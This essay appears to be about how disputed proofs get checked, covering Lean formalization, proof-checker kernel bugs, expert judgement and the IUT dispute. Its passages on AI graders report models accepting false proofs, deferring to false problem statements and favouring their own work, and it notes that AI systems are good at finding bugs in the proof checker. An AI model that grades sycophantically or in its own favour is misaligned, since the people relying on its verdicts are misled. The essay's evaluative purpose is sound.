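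The exchange took only four days, largely because Nelson gave definite answers. Once he said which checker he was using, Tao could show what went wrong with that choice. But an author's withdrawal does not prove that the critic was right. Two days after Nelson withdrew his claim, Raatikainen (2011), in *inconsistency of P*, told the same list that he was not convinced Tao and Tausk had found the true flaw, because several of their statements about Chaitin's theorem seemed to him plainly false. He added that he might not have understood the later steps.

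Nelson had also been checking his work by computer. *Here we go again* (2011) quotes his report that a program called qea had taken 93 seconds to verify the 733 axioms, definitions and theorems in his book so far. The error was in his plan for the rest of the book, which he had not yet written out for the program to check.

Finding the gap in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took much longer. Wiles announced the proof in June 1993. According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke*, the journal's editor divided the 200-page manuscript among six reviewers, and Katz and a French colleague, Luc Illusie, spent two months checking every logical step in Katz's section. Katz questioned Wiles in private, and in late August Wiles sent them an explanation that they could not accept.

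The proof needed a precise upper bound on the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group, and Wiles's calculation of the bound was incomplete, as he said publicly in December. Kenneth Ribet's *Galois representations and modular forms* explains that Wiles had noticed early on that the bound would follow if certain other objects, called Hecke algebras, had a property called complete intersection. In September 1994, Wiles and Richard Taylor completed the proof by showing that they did. Faltings (1995), in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles*, points out that their paper goes around the gap rather than closing it.

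This kind of questioning saves less work than the proves-too-much test. Two experts needed two months for one section, and they found the gap because they wouldn't accept a step they couldn't reconstruct. Private questioning also depends on the author admitting the problem. If the author doesn't, outsiders may be left with two incompatible accounts, as happened after Scholze and Stix's week in Kyoto.

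### Looking for a counterexample

A critic who has a counterexample can refute a claim without discussing its proof, but the counterexample may itself be hard to check, and this can delay its acceptance for years.

In 1991, Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem about describing spaces by algebra. It concerned only a space's homotopy type, meaning the features that survive stretching and bending. The algebraic description, called an ∞-groupoid, consists of the points of the space, the paths between them, the deformations of one path into another, and so on through every dimension. Joining three paths gives the same route whether we start with the first two or the last two, but we travel it at different speeds. A strict ∞-groupoid treats the two results as equal. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that a version with strict rules of this kind could still describe every homotopy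 type.

In 1998, Carlos Simpson argued that a description built on the strict rules could not capture even the ordinary sphere. The sphere has a two-dimensional feature, because its surface encloses a hollow, and a subtler three-dimensional feature that depends on the first. He showed that the rules force features in these two dimensions to be independent, so the description loses the connection.

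Simpson did not identify the mistake in the published proof, so, as Voevodsky later explained, it was unclear whether the error was in his paper with Kapranov or in Simpson's. Until the autumn of 2013, Voevodsky remained sure that he and Kapranov were right. Other mathematicians avoided using the theorem, but nobody challenged the pair about it, which Voevodsky attributed partly to their strong reputations. The disagreement could last fifteen years because Simpson's counterexample was itself a difficult argument.

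The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is much easier to check. The general conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller stated in 1939, concerns maps that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it magnifies a small volume around each point, and is negative if the map also produces a mirror image. When the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map does not crush or fold the space near any point. According to the conjecture, another polynomial map can always undo such a map. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* mentions that the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner were among those whose claimed proofs contained subtle errors.

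On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample on X that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the post. The map sends the point (x, y, z) to (f₁, f₂, f₃), where

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

There are two things to check, both of which appear in *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). First, the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0). The first point is easy, because x and y are zero. At the second, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and

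f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0,

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The third point maps to (−1/4, 0, 0) in the same way. The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points.

Second, the Jacobian determinant has to be constant. We calculate it from the nine rates at which f₁, f₂ and f₃ change with x, y and z. On the plane y = 0 this is short enough to do by hand, and gives

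−18x⁴z² + 18x²z − 18x²z + 18x⁴z² − 2 = −2.

Many more terms appear away from that plane, but they also cancel and leave −2. Any computer algebra program can quickly confirm this.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked both facts in the proof assistant Isabelle. Their entry has the same date as Alpöge's post. They also verified that the conjecture fails in every higher dimension, because we can extend the map with extra coordinates that it leaves unchanged. They make no claim about two dimensions, where the conjecture remained open.

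*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives another way to see that the map has no polynomial inverse. The map's third formula, f₃, factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). If the map had a polynomial inverse, substituting the inverse's formulas into f₃ would give a single variable, which cannot be factored.

A reader who does these calculations doesn't have to trust Alpöge or the AI model, or know how the model found the map. The counterexample also refutes every claimed proof of the conjecture in three or more dimensions, including proofs nobody has read. Any claimed proof of the two-dimensional case must be wrong if it would work equally well in three dimensions.

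But the long search before 2026 shows that failing to find a counterexample is only weak evidence that none exists. Mathematicians had verified the conjecture in two dimensions for polynomials up to degree 100. They had also proved it in every dimension for those of degree at most 2, as *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) states. Alpöge's map is a counterexample in only three dimensions and has degree 7, but nobody had found one like it in 87 years.

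### Bad proofs of true statements

Checking a claim's consequences can show that the claim is false, but it can't expose a bad proof of a true claim. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so checking the answer won't reveal that the method is invalid. Crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2.

Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a gap in a calculation that testing individual exponents could not reveal, because the theorem is true. By 1993, others had used computers to confirm the theorem for every exponent up to four million, and continuing to four billion would not have exposed the gap.

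The same difficulty arises with the numerical estimates that Mochizuki and four colleagues derived from IUT and published in 2022. Because the abc conjecture allows finitely many exceptions, no single example can refute it. The new paper gives an explicit inequality, which an example could refute. It states that for every triple the conjecture covers, and every ε above 0 and up to 1, the product abc is at most 16 times the larger of

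exp(1.7 · 10³⁰ · ε^(−166/81)) and rad(abc)^(3(1+ε)).

The first of these numbers is smallest when ε is 1, and even then it has more than 7 · 10²⁹ digits. A triple could violate the inequality only if its product abc were larger than this number, and no existing computer could store that many digits. For Reyssat's triple, abc has 14 digits. Every triple that anyone has written out therefore satisfies the estimate, whether or not Corollary 3.12 has a proof.

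The paper also deduces Fermat's Last Theorem for all prime exponents above 1.615 · 10¹⁴, and uses earlier results to cover the remaining exponents. This would be an impressive new proof if IUT is right, but the conclusion is no evidence for IUT, since Wiles and Taylor had already established it. Passing a test is good evidence for a proof only if a wrong proof would probably have failed it. Most number theorists expect the abc conjecture to be true, so they would expect even a faulty derivation of it to have true consequences.

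Such a check exposed a mistake in the IUT papers in 2012. Vesselin Dimitrov and Akshay Venkatesh told Mochizuki that an inequality in the first version of his fourth paper was so strong that it contradicted known results about abc triples. He acknowledged the error and revised the paper, which removed the conflict but did not change the argument for Corollary 3.12.

A proves-too-much test could examine that argument more directly, because the analogue of the abc conjecture is false for the polynomials that Project LANA compared with the integers. Their coefficients are remainders on division by 3, and a polynomial's degree corresponds to a number's size. For these polynomials, t³ + 1 = (t + 1)³, t⁹ + 1 = (t + 1)⁹, and so on. The degrees grow without limit, but the only prime factors of the terms are t and t + 1, so the radical stays the same. Any correct proof of the abc conjecture must therefore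 use some property of whole numbers that these polynomials lack. To apply the test to IUT, a reader would have to find where Mochizuki's argument uses such a property. This requires knowing what justifies each step, and most readers have been unable to find out what justifies the step at Corollary 3.12.

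## Handing the check to a computer: what that settles and what it leaves open

A proof assistant is another way to deal with a step that nobody can explain, and it works whether or not the reader has learned the theory. The need for such a check became clear after twelve referees spent four years on one famous proof and could not finish checking it.

### The Kepler conjecture and the Liquid Tensor Experiment

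In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the density of a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges. They reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to about 5,000 configurations, then had computers solve around 100,000 optimization problems to show that none of them is denser than the pyramid. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

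As Xataka recounts, the twelve referees worked for the *Annals of Mathematics* and were 99% certain the proof was correct. They could not say where the remaining doubt lay, so Hales had nothing to correct. He concluded that only a machine could end the argument. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to rewrite both the text and the computer calculations for proof assistants. He and his collaborators finished in August 2014, so the formal check took almost three times as long as the refereeing.

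The next well-known case began in December 2020, when Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen needed for condensed mathematics, a new framework for studying continuous objects with the tools of algebra. Scholze wrote in his request that he had "small lingering doubts" about his proof. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that he worked out the argument in five days, almost entirely in his head, and feared he would lose track of it if he stopped for the weekend. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for the result.

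Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who later joined Project LANA, led the work, known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. The team verified the hardest part in half a year and the whole theorem by July 2022.

Scholze learned from the computer check that his proof was correct and also why it worked. At one point the proof replaces the real numbers with a more complicated system built from whole numbers, and he had not understood why this was necessary. The team had to formalize a good deal of convex geometry, the study of shapes that contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. The shapes in Scholze's original problem are not convex. In the plane, for example, the points with √|x| + √|y| ≤ 1 include (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not the point halfway between them, where the sum is about 1.41. Scholze realized that switching to the whole-number system turns a problem about non-convex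 shapes into one about convex shapes.

Lean also made the argument easier to follow. Scholze had struggled to keep all its objects in mind at once. Lean always showed Commelin what remained to prove, so he could work one or two steps ahead without understanding the whole. But he also had an author who could answer his questions in terms he could write in Lean.

### Fermat and Riemann in 2026

Flyspeck took eleven years, whereas Claude, Anthropic's AI model, formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days in 2026. By Anthropic's account, dozens of copies of the model wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. The result is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean users maintain and human experts review.

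The agents followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's proof. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, occasionally told them which part to do next. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of one another's work. They succeeded on a platform that kept a map of all the theorem statements and the links between them, so an agent could work on one statement without waiting for the proofs of the others.

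Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code himself and confirmed the result, so we don't have to take the company's word for it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also said we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Specialists had understood Wiles's proof for thirty years, and hardly any of them doubted it.

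The Riemann hypothesis was different because the Lean proof came first. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians get by extending the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to almost all complex numbers s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would tightly limit how irregularly the primes can be distributed.

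On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines. He had found the proof with Claude and did not provide a conventional paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. The code also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

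An online guide to the code, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three stages. The first proves an upper bound on certain sums over prime powers that holds throughout long stretches of the number line. The second shows that a zero with real part above 1/2 would violate this bound. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs a nontrivial zero at s with one at 1 − s, to rule out real parts below 1/2 as well. The last two stages are standard analysis. The first is harder and draws on several advanced parts of number theory.

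The code was much longer than the argument needed. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge acknowledged many unnecessary developments in it, and that he had been joking when he mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions of the proof, written with Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is easier to read, and the other has about 76,000.

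### Is it the right theorem?

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog Xena. He listed four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it: whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a flaw in Lean.

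Buzzard illustrates the first question with a short piece of code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, and would report an error only if someone tried to prove it.

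For the Riemann hypothesis this question was easy to answer. Alpöge used a definition already in Mathlib, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the year before. The one-line definition states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to assign one. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows that two short files contain everything Alpöge claims, so a reader who understands them can know what the code proves without reading the other 175,185 files.

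Other theorems need far more definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups of symmetries. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI systems wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false.

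That is reasonable for a theorem mathematicians already believe, but a mistaken definition can also make a theorem too easy to prove. For example, if nothing satisfies the definition of a "safe agent", any statement about all safe agents is true but useless. Alignment researchers have no agreed definitions to compare such a statement with.

Buzzard counts about 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the code proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who sees it may assume that it proves the main theorem.

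The question is harder still when people disagree about what counts as solving the original problem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) called it a solution to the Clay Institute's prize problem and reported that OpenAI had put its results fully into Lean. Enter.co wrote that OpenAI claimed to have solved only part of the problem.

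A Lean check cannot settle which of these descriptions is right, because the official problem is written in English. In it, Charles Fefferman accepts a proof of any one of four statements. In two of them, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, either in unlimited space or in a space that repeats periodically. In the other two, the motion can break down, and whoever writes the proof may also choose a smooth outside force that acts on the fluid. A breakdown that needs such a force would satisfy Fefferman's wording but leave open whether the motion can break down without one. Someone therefore has to find out which statement the Lean code contains, and mathematicians could still disagree about whether it answers the question they cared about.

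The objection to OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof is more specific. The committee of physicists that had been holding the proof back later released the Lean code. OpenAI had said the work included a proof that the theory exists, which is part of another Clay problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit objected that the problem's official text excludes this type of proof. The proof takes a series of approximations and shows that some of them converge to a limit. This is not enough by itself, because the limit might lack the properties that a physical theory needs. If Woit is right, OpenAI's claim about the prize problem could be misleading even if the Lean proof has no errors.

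### Does the software do its job?

Some claims have already failed Buzzard's second question, whether the code compiles. In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2026), he recalls dismissing an earlier announcement about Navier–Stokes on the first day because the Lean code its author posted as evidence did not compile. Compiling can also be a practical obstacle. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

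Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof. Enter.co reports that one independent rebuild, on an offline machine, produced more than 61.5 billion bytes, all identical to the original.

The third question is necessary because a programmer can give any name to any statement. A theorem called "RiemannHypothesis" might depend on an altered definition thousands of files away. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib and leaves the proof blank. Two independent programs then compared this file with Alpöge's code, including all the definitions behind the statement, and the comparison showed that the code proves exactly that theorem.

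A proof can also include its conclusion as a hidden assumption. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list also shows whether the author has left a step blank. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found only Lean's three standard axioms. One treats logically equivalent statements as equal, another lets a proof choose an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets it treat related objects as a single object.

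Finally, the program that checks the proof may have a bug. Lean depends on a small component called the kernel, which checks every step. If the kernel is sound, mistakes elsewhere in Lean can't let a false theorem through. In July 2026, somebody published Lean code that appeared to prove the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. Lean accepted it only because the kernel had a bug.

To check one complicated type of definition, the kernel first built a simpler version of it. Parts of the original that had no effect on the simpler version disappeared before the kernel had checked them. An author could hide something meaningless in such a part and use it to derive a contradiction, from which every statement follows. Another part of Lean would have caught the mistake in ordinary Lean code, but a program could send the definition straight to the kernel. The developers pushed a fix within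 an hour of receiving the report. More worryingly, the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker.

Further bugs turned up over the following weeks, because AI systems had become good at finding them. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. This also addresses the worry that Lean's logic, and not just its software, might be faulty. A compiler bug could still make con-leche give a wrong answer, so the developers also translated con-leche into another programming language.

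Nanoda and con-leche accepted the full Riemann proof, and Lean's own kernel accepted all 175,187 files. Sutherland's con-leche run took just over three minutes. Rubinstein (2026) then reported on 26 November, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that six kernels had accepted the 76,000-line version.

These checks are less independent than one might expect from their number. Claude helped find the Riemann proof. Under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, it also wrote con-leche and the proof that con-leche is sound. Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code to run their checks. Lean's own kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have misled people about both that proof and the Riemann proof.

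For the Riemann result to be wrong, though, several programs by different people would have to fail on the same proof. These programs are conventional ones that follow fixed rules, so they don't share the failings of a language model. They also checked an exported copy of the proof that could not run hidden instructions, and Sutherland and Rubinstein published files that let others repeat their checks. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has yet to see an AI system try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

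Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof while others were still checking it. The Kepler referees were about as certain after four years. According to Xataka, Sutherland put the chance of a problem at approximately zero once he had done his checks. Anyone who doubts the Riemann proof can run another checker, whereas the Kepler referees had run out of ways to reduce their doubt.

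### What a failed formalization cannot show

The mathematician Timothy Chow has pointed out that proof assistants can settle a dispute over a proof in only one direction. If someone completes a formalization of a correctly stated theorem, the theorem is true and the dispute is over. A failed attempt does not show that the author had no proof, because the author can always say that the people formalizing it misunderstood it or gave up too early.

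A successful computer check of IUT would be decisive. Mathematicians can state the abc conjecture in Lean in a few lines, so Buzzard's first question would be easy to answer, and nobody would have to accept Mochizuki's account of his theory. If Lean accepted a proof of abc that went through Corollary 3.12, Scholze and Stix would have to be wrong about whether the method can work, even if nobody could yet identify their mistake.

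A failed attempt to formalize the proof would leave the dispute roughly where it is. Project LANA's members cannot prove the equation they need for Corollary 3.12, so their Lean version would have a blank step there. The blank would not show whether no proof exists or nobody has written one down. Formalizing Scholze and Stix's argument would not help much either, since Mochizuki accepts its logic and denies only that it describes his theory.

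Mochizuki could reduce the asymmetry by approving a Lean version of Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, with every definition written out, before anyone tries to prove the step between them. A critic could then look for a case in which the theorem holds and the corollary fails. If Lean confirmed such a case, Mochizuki could no longer reply that the critic had refuted a different theory, because he would have approved the statements. Without his approval, people would keep arguing about whether the formal definitions were the right ones.

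As formalization gets easier, a failure to formalize a proof also becomes stronger evidence against it. In 2012, the lack of a formal proof was no evidence against IUT, since hardly any research-level proof had one. If AI systems can now formalize most established proofs in days or weeks, and several serious attempts at IUT all get stuck at the same equation, it becomes more likely that the equation has no proof. But the comparison with Fermat's Last Theorem somewhat overstates what the AI can do, because Claude started from a proof that experts had explained thoroughly. Mochizuki could still say that his critics had given the system a poor account of his theory.

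An AI system might also prove the abc conjecture in some other way. That would show that the conjecture is true, but not that Corollary 3.12 follows from the pages before it. Even if the system repaired Mochizuki's argument, mathematicians would have to judge something Lean couldn't settle, which is whether the repair was in his papers all along or was a new idea.

### Is a correct proof enough?

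Two days after Alpöge's announcement, hardly anyone who had looked at the checks doubted the result. Enter.co quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet. Mathematicians disagree about how much that lack of understanding matters.

One argument for accepting such a proof is that people can use a theorem without understanding why it is true. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for whether a number n is prime, but could guarantee its answers only by assuming a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis. Eric Bach later showed that, under the same assumption, it is enough to repeat a simple calculation for every whole number up to 2(ln n)². For a 100-digit number, that means about 106,000 repetitions. Alpöge's code covers the Dirichlet L-functions that this argument needs, so the guarantee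 no longer depends on an unproved assumption, and a programmer can rely on the test without knowing how the proof works. Many other results that number theorists have proved under the same assumption also become theorems.

Formal checking could also relieve referees, who can't keep up with AI-written proofs. Anthropic argues that formal proofs may be the only practical way for mathematicians to keep up, though it doesn't think they should replace readable explanations. Buzzard expects AI formalization to reduce referees' work and expose errors in published papers.

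Some mathematicians, however, object to releasing a proof in this form at all. Brian Conrad, whom Off the Kuff also quotes, called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had published a proof he did not fully understand. Tao makes a milder criticism, that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete. An author who has a certificate but doesn't understand the proof can't say which assumptions it really needs, whether its method would work on a neighbouring problem or where it resembles earlier work, so other people have to find out.

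Alex Kontorovich takes a position between these two. In *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, an Associated Press report in Japan Today, he says that he does not understand the proof yet, but that a proof that passes the computer's check will very probably convince him once he has worked through it. On this view, readers used to become convinced of a proof by understanding it, but with a certificate they can be sure before they start that the effort of understanding it will not be wasted.

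Kontorovich's view seems right for a theorem stated as clearly as the Riemann hypothesis. The certificate is enough for anyone who only wants to use the result, and denying that the theorem is proved would throw away reliable information. But the certificate is enough only because mathematicians understood the statement before they had a proof. When the statement is new, people need to understand the theory before they can say what the certificate proves.

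The Clay Institute has not decided whether the proof qualifies for its prize. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the prize rules come from "a pre-AI era".

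Rubinstein has begun to write the proof out for human readers, with the help of three AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November deduces the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory, but does not yet fully prove any of them.

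## Weighing experts' verdicts when they conflict

No proof assistant has checked Corollary 3.12, so anyone who hasn't studied IUT has to rely on experts, and the experts disagree. The weight a verdict deserves depends on how often experts like the one who gave it are wrong. When several experts agree, it also depends on whether each of them checked the proof or some are repeating another's verdict.

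### How far to trust one reader

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, watched eight research mathematicians think aloud as they judged eight short arguments in number theory. Four of the arguments were the kind a student might hand in, and four were at the level of an advanced undergraduate course. None of the mathematicians specialized in number theory. On six of the eight arguments, all the mathematicians who reached a verdict agreed. But half of the mathematicians could not confirm a particular step in a proof that the *American Mathematical Monthly* had published.

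They disagreed most about a five-line student argument that n is divisible by 3 whenever n² is. The argument goes straight from n · n = 3x to the conclusion. The step is valid because a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, but the student doesn't mention that theorem. Five of the eight rejected the argument, and all of them struggled with it. Weber thinks this was because they didn't know which theorems the student was entitled to use. They all knew the conclusion was true, so they were disagreeing about how much an author may leave out.

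Altogether, the eight made 225 judgements about individual steps. In 122 they accepted the step immediately without comment, in 20 they rejected it, and in six they could not decide. The other 77 needed some thought, and in 19 of these a mathematician accepted a general claim after looking only at examples. One claim was that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even. A participant tried a = 2, got 10 and moved on. The claim is true, because 3ᵃ is then a power of 9 and every power of 9 leaves a remainder of 1, but one example doesn't prove it. Experienced readers are good at guessing which claims are safe, so they can usually read this way without harm, but they are most likely to miss a false step that looks routine.

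Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians were substantially divided, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who rejected it were more confident. But most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when shown an objection that other mathematicians had raised. They may have thought the objection concerned a detail any reader could supply.

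Mathematicians agree more about ordinary proofs than about unusual ones. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments qualified as proofs. There was a strong consensus on the arguments that used standard methods, but not on one that relied on a picture or one that relied on a computer. The participants also knew that many colleagues might disagree with them about those two. One expert's verdict is therefore a better guide to a conventional proof than to one in a new style, although outsiders need more guidance with the new style.

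Many mathematicians who believe a theorem have not checked its proof. *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, describes a survey of 118 research mathematicians, 72% of whom said it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof because an academic journal had published it. The quality of a respected journal often increased the confidence of 67%, and 83% were often very confident in a proof from such a journal because they trusted its author. When reading a published proof, 74% said they sometimes tried to understand it without checking that it was correct. Greiffenhagen notes that researchers tend to look through a paper for passages that might help their own work rather than read it from start to end.

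Mathematicians differ a good deal in how much they rely on others' judgment. In an earlier set of interviews, one said about whether a proof is correct, "If it's in a journal, then I assume it is". Another said that she could not use a result whose proof she hadn't followed, even if somebody she respected immensely believed it.

Referees should be more careful, but some of them also rely on the author's name. Of 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 39% agreed that they were often very confident in a manuscript's proof because they trusted its author, and 41% disagreed. In an experiment with 190 mathematicians, half were told that the argument they were reading came from a textbook by J. E. Littlewood, a famous analyst. On a 100-point scale of persuasiveness, they rated it over 17 points higher than the other half did. But the argument was not a full proof, and the effect disappeared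 when the participants read full proofs. Weber and colleagues say those proofs may have been too simple for the author's name to matter.

Even a reader who checks every step has to decide how serious a gap is. In the second round of First Proof, a test of AI systems on unpublished research problems, the organizers paid experts to spend two days at Harvard grading the answers together. Scientific American reports that they counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to patch, a standard many journals also use. Some answers were borderline.

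### AI systems as graders

Using an AI system to grade a proof costs far less than paying an expert, so several groups have measured how well these systems grade. The systems do well on average but poorly when nearly all the candidate proofs are wrong, which is when a false acceptance is most likely.

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that leading models agreed with human graders more than 90% of the time on one standard test. The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to grade 48 attempted solutions to two hard problems from the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven as correct. It still accepted some flawed solutions when given a correct one for comparison.

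AI graders also make mistakes on research mathematics. In *LemmaBench* (2026), an AI judge graded AI-written proofs of research-level lemmas. Human experts confirmed only 67% to 83% of the proofs the judge passed. When the judge had to approve every step separately, it tended to reject proofs for imprecision that a mathematician would consider insignificant.

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, compared three inexpensive models with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on proofs that people had already graded. Two of the inexpensive models matched the human pass-or-fail decisions about as often as the expensive models did. Grayzel also tried different ways of combining the three inexpensive models' verdicts on the full set of 1,000 proofs. When all three had to approve a proof, the human graders had also passed 85.5% of the approved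 proofs, so about one approval in seven was a mistake.

Those judges had a correct proof and a marking scheme to work from, which nobody has for a new theorem. This may be why *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) rejected the inexpensive judges it tried, including one that Grayzel had found competitive. It found them either too inaccurate or biased towards proofs by certain models, but cites other work in which the most capable models judged correctness well.

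An AI judge may also defer to whoever set the problem. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes a question that asks for a proof of an "if and only if" statement about networks, although one direction is false. Some AI systems noticed this and gave a counterexample, as a good mathematician would. The AI judges marked these answers down for not proving the statement.

Another question asked for a proof of a false statement in algebra. Some solvers' proofs relied on the false claim that the polynomials in two variables x and y form a principal ideal domain. If they did, some polynomial would divide both x and y and also be a combination of them. Only nonzero constants divide both, but every combination of x and y is zero when x and y are both zero. Nearly every leading AI judge still gave these proofs 0.9 out of 1.

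The same deference affects AI systems when they write proofs. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites BrokenMath, a test in which models had to prove theorems that the test's designers had deliberately made false. The strongest model tested still "proved" about 29% of them. Someone who asks an AI system to confirm a proof should therefore also ask it to refute the theorem, and compare the answers.

A model may also be too lenient towards its own work. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader built on OpenAI's o3 model made serious grading errors on 28.9% of o3's own solutions, compared with 23.3% or fewer for other models' solutions. It also sometimes gave partial credit to a proof that a false claim had invalidated, because it treated the error as a missing justification.

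These errors went in both directions, so they don't prove favouritism. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measures favouritism more directly, as how much more often a model accepts an incorrect proof when it wrote the proof itself. If a model accepts 20% of its own incorrect proofs and 12% of other models', for example, the difference is 8 percentage points. Newer models may do better on all these tests, but a user would need to measure a model's error rates on the relevant kind of proof before relying on it.

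### The journal's decision on IUT

Most mathematicians rely on a journal's verdict, but acceptance did little to settle the dispute over IUT. Mochizuki's four papers appeared in *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* (PRIMS), a respected journal run by the institute in Kyoto where he has spent most of his career. He is also the journal's editor-in-chief.

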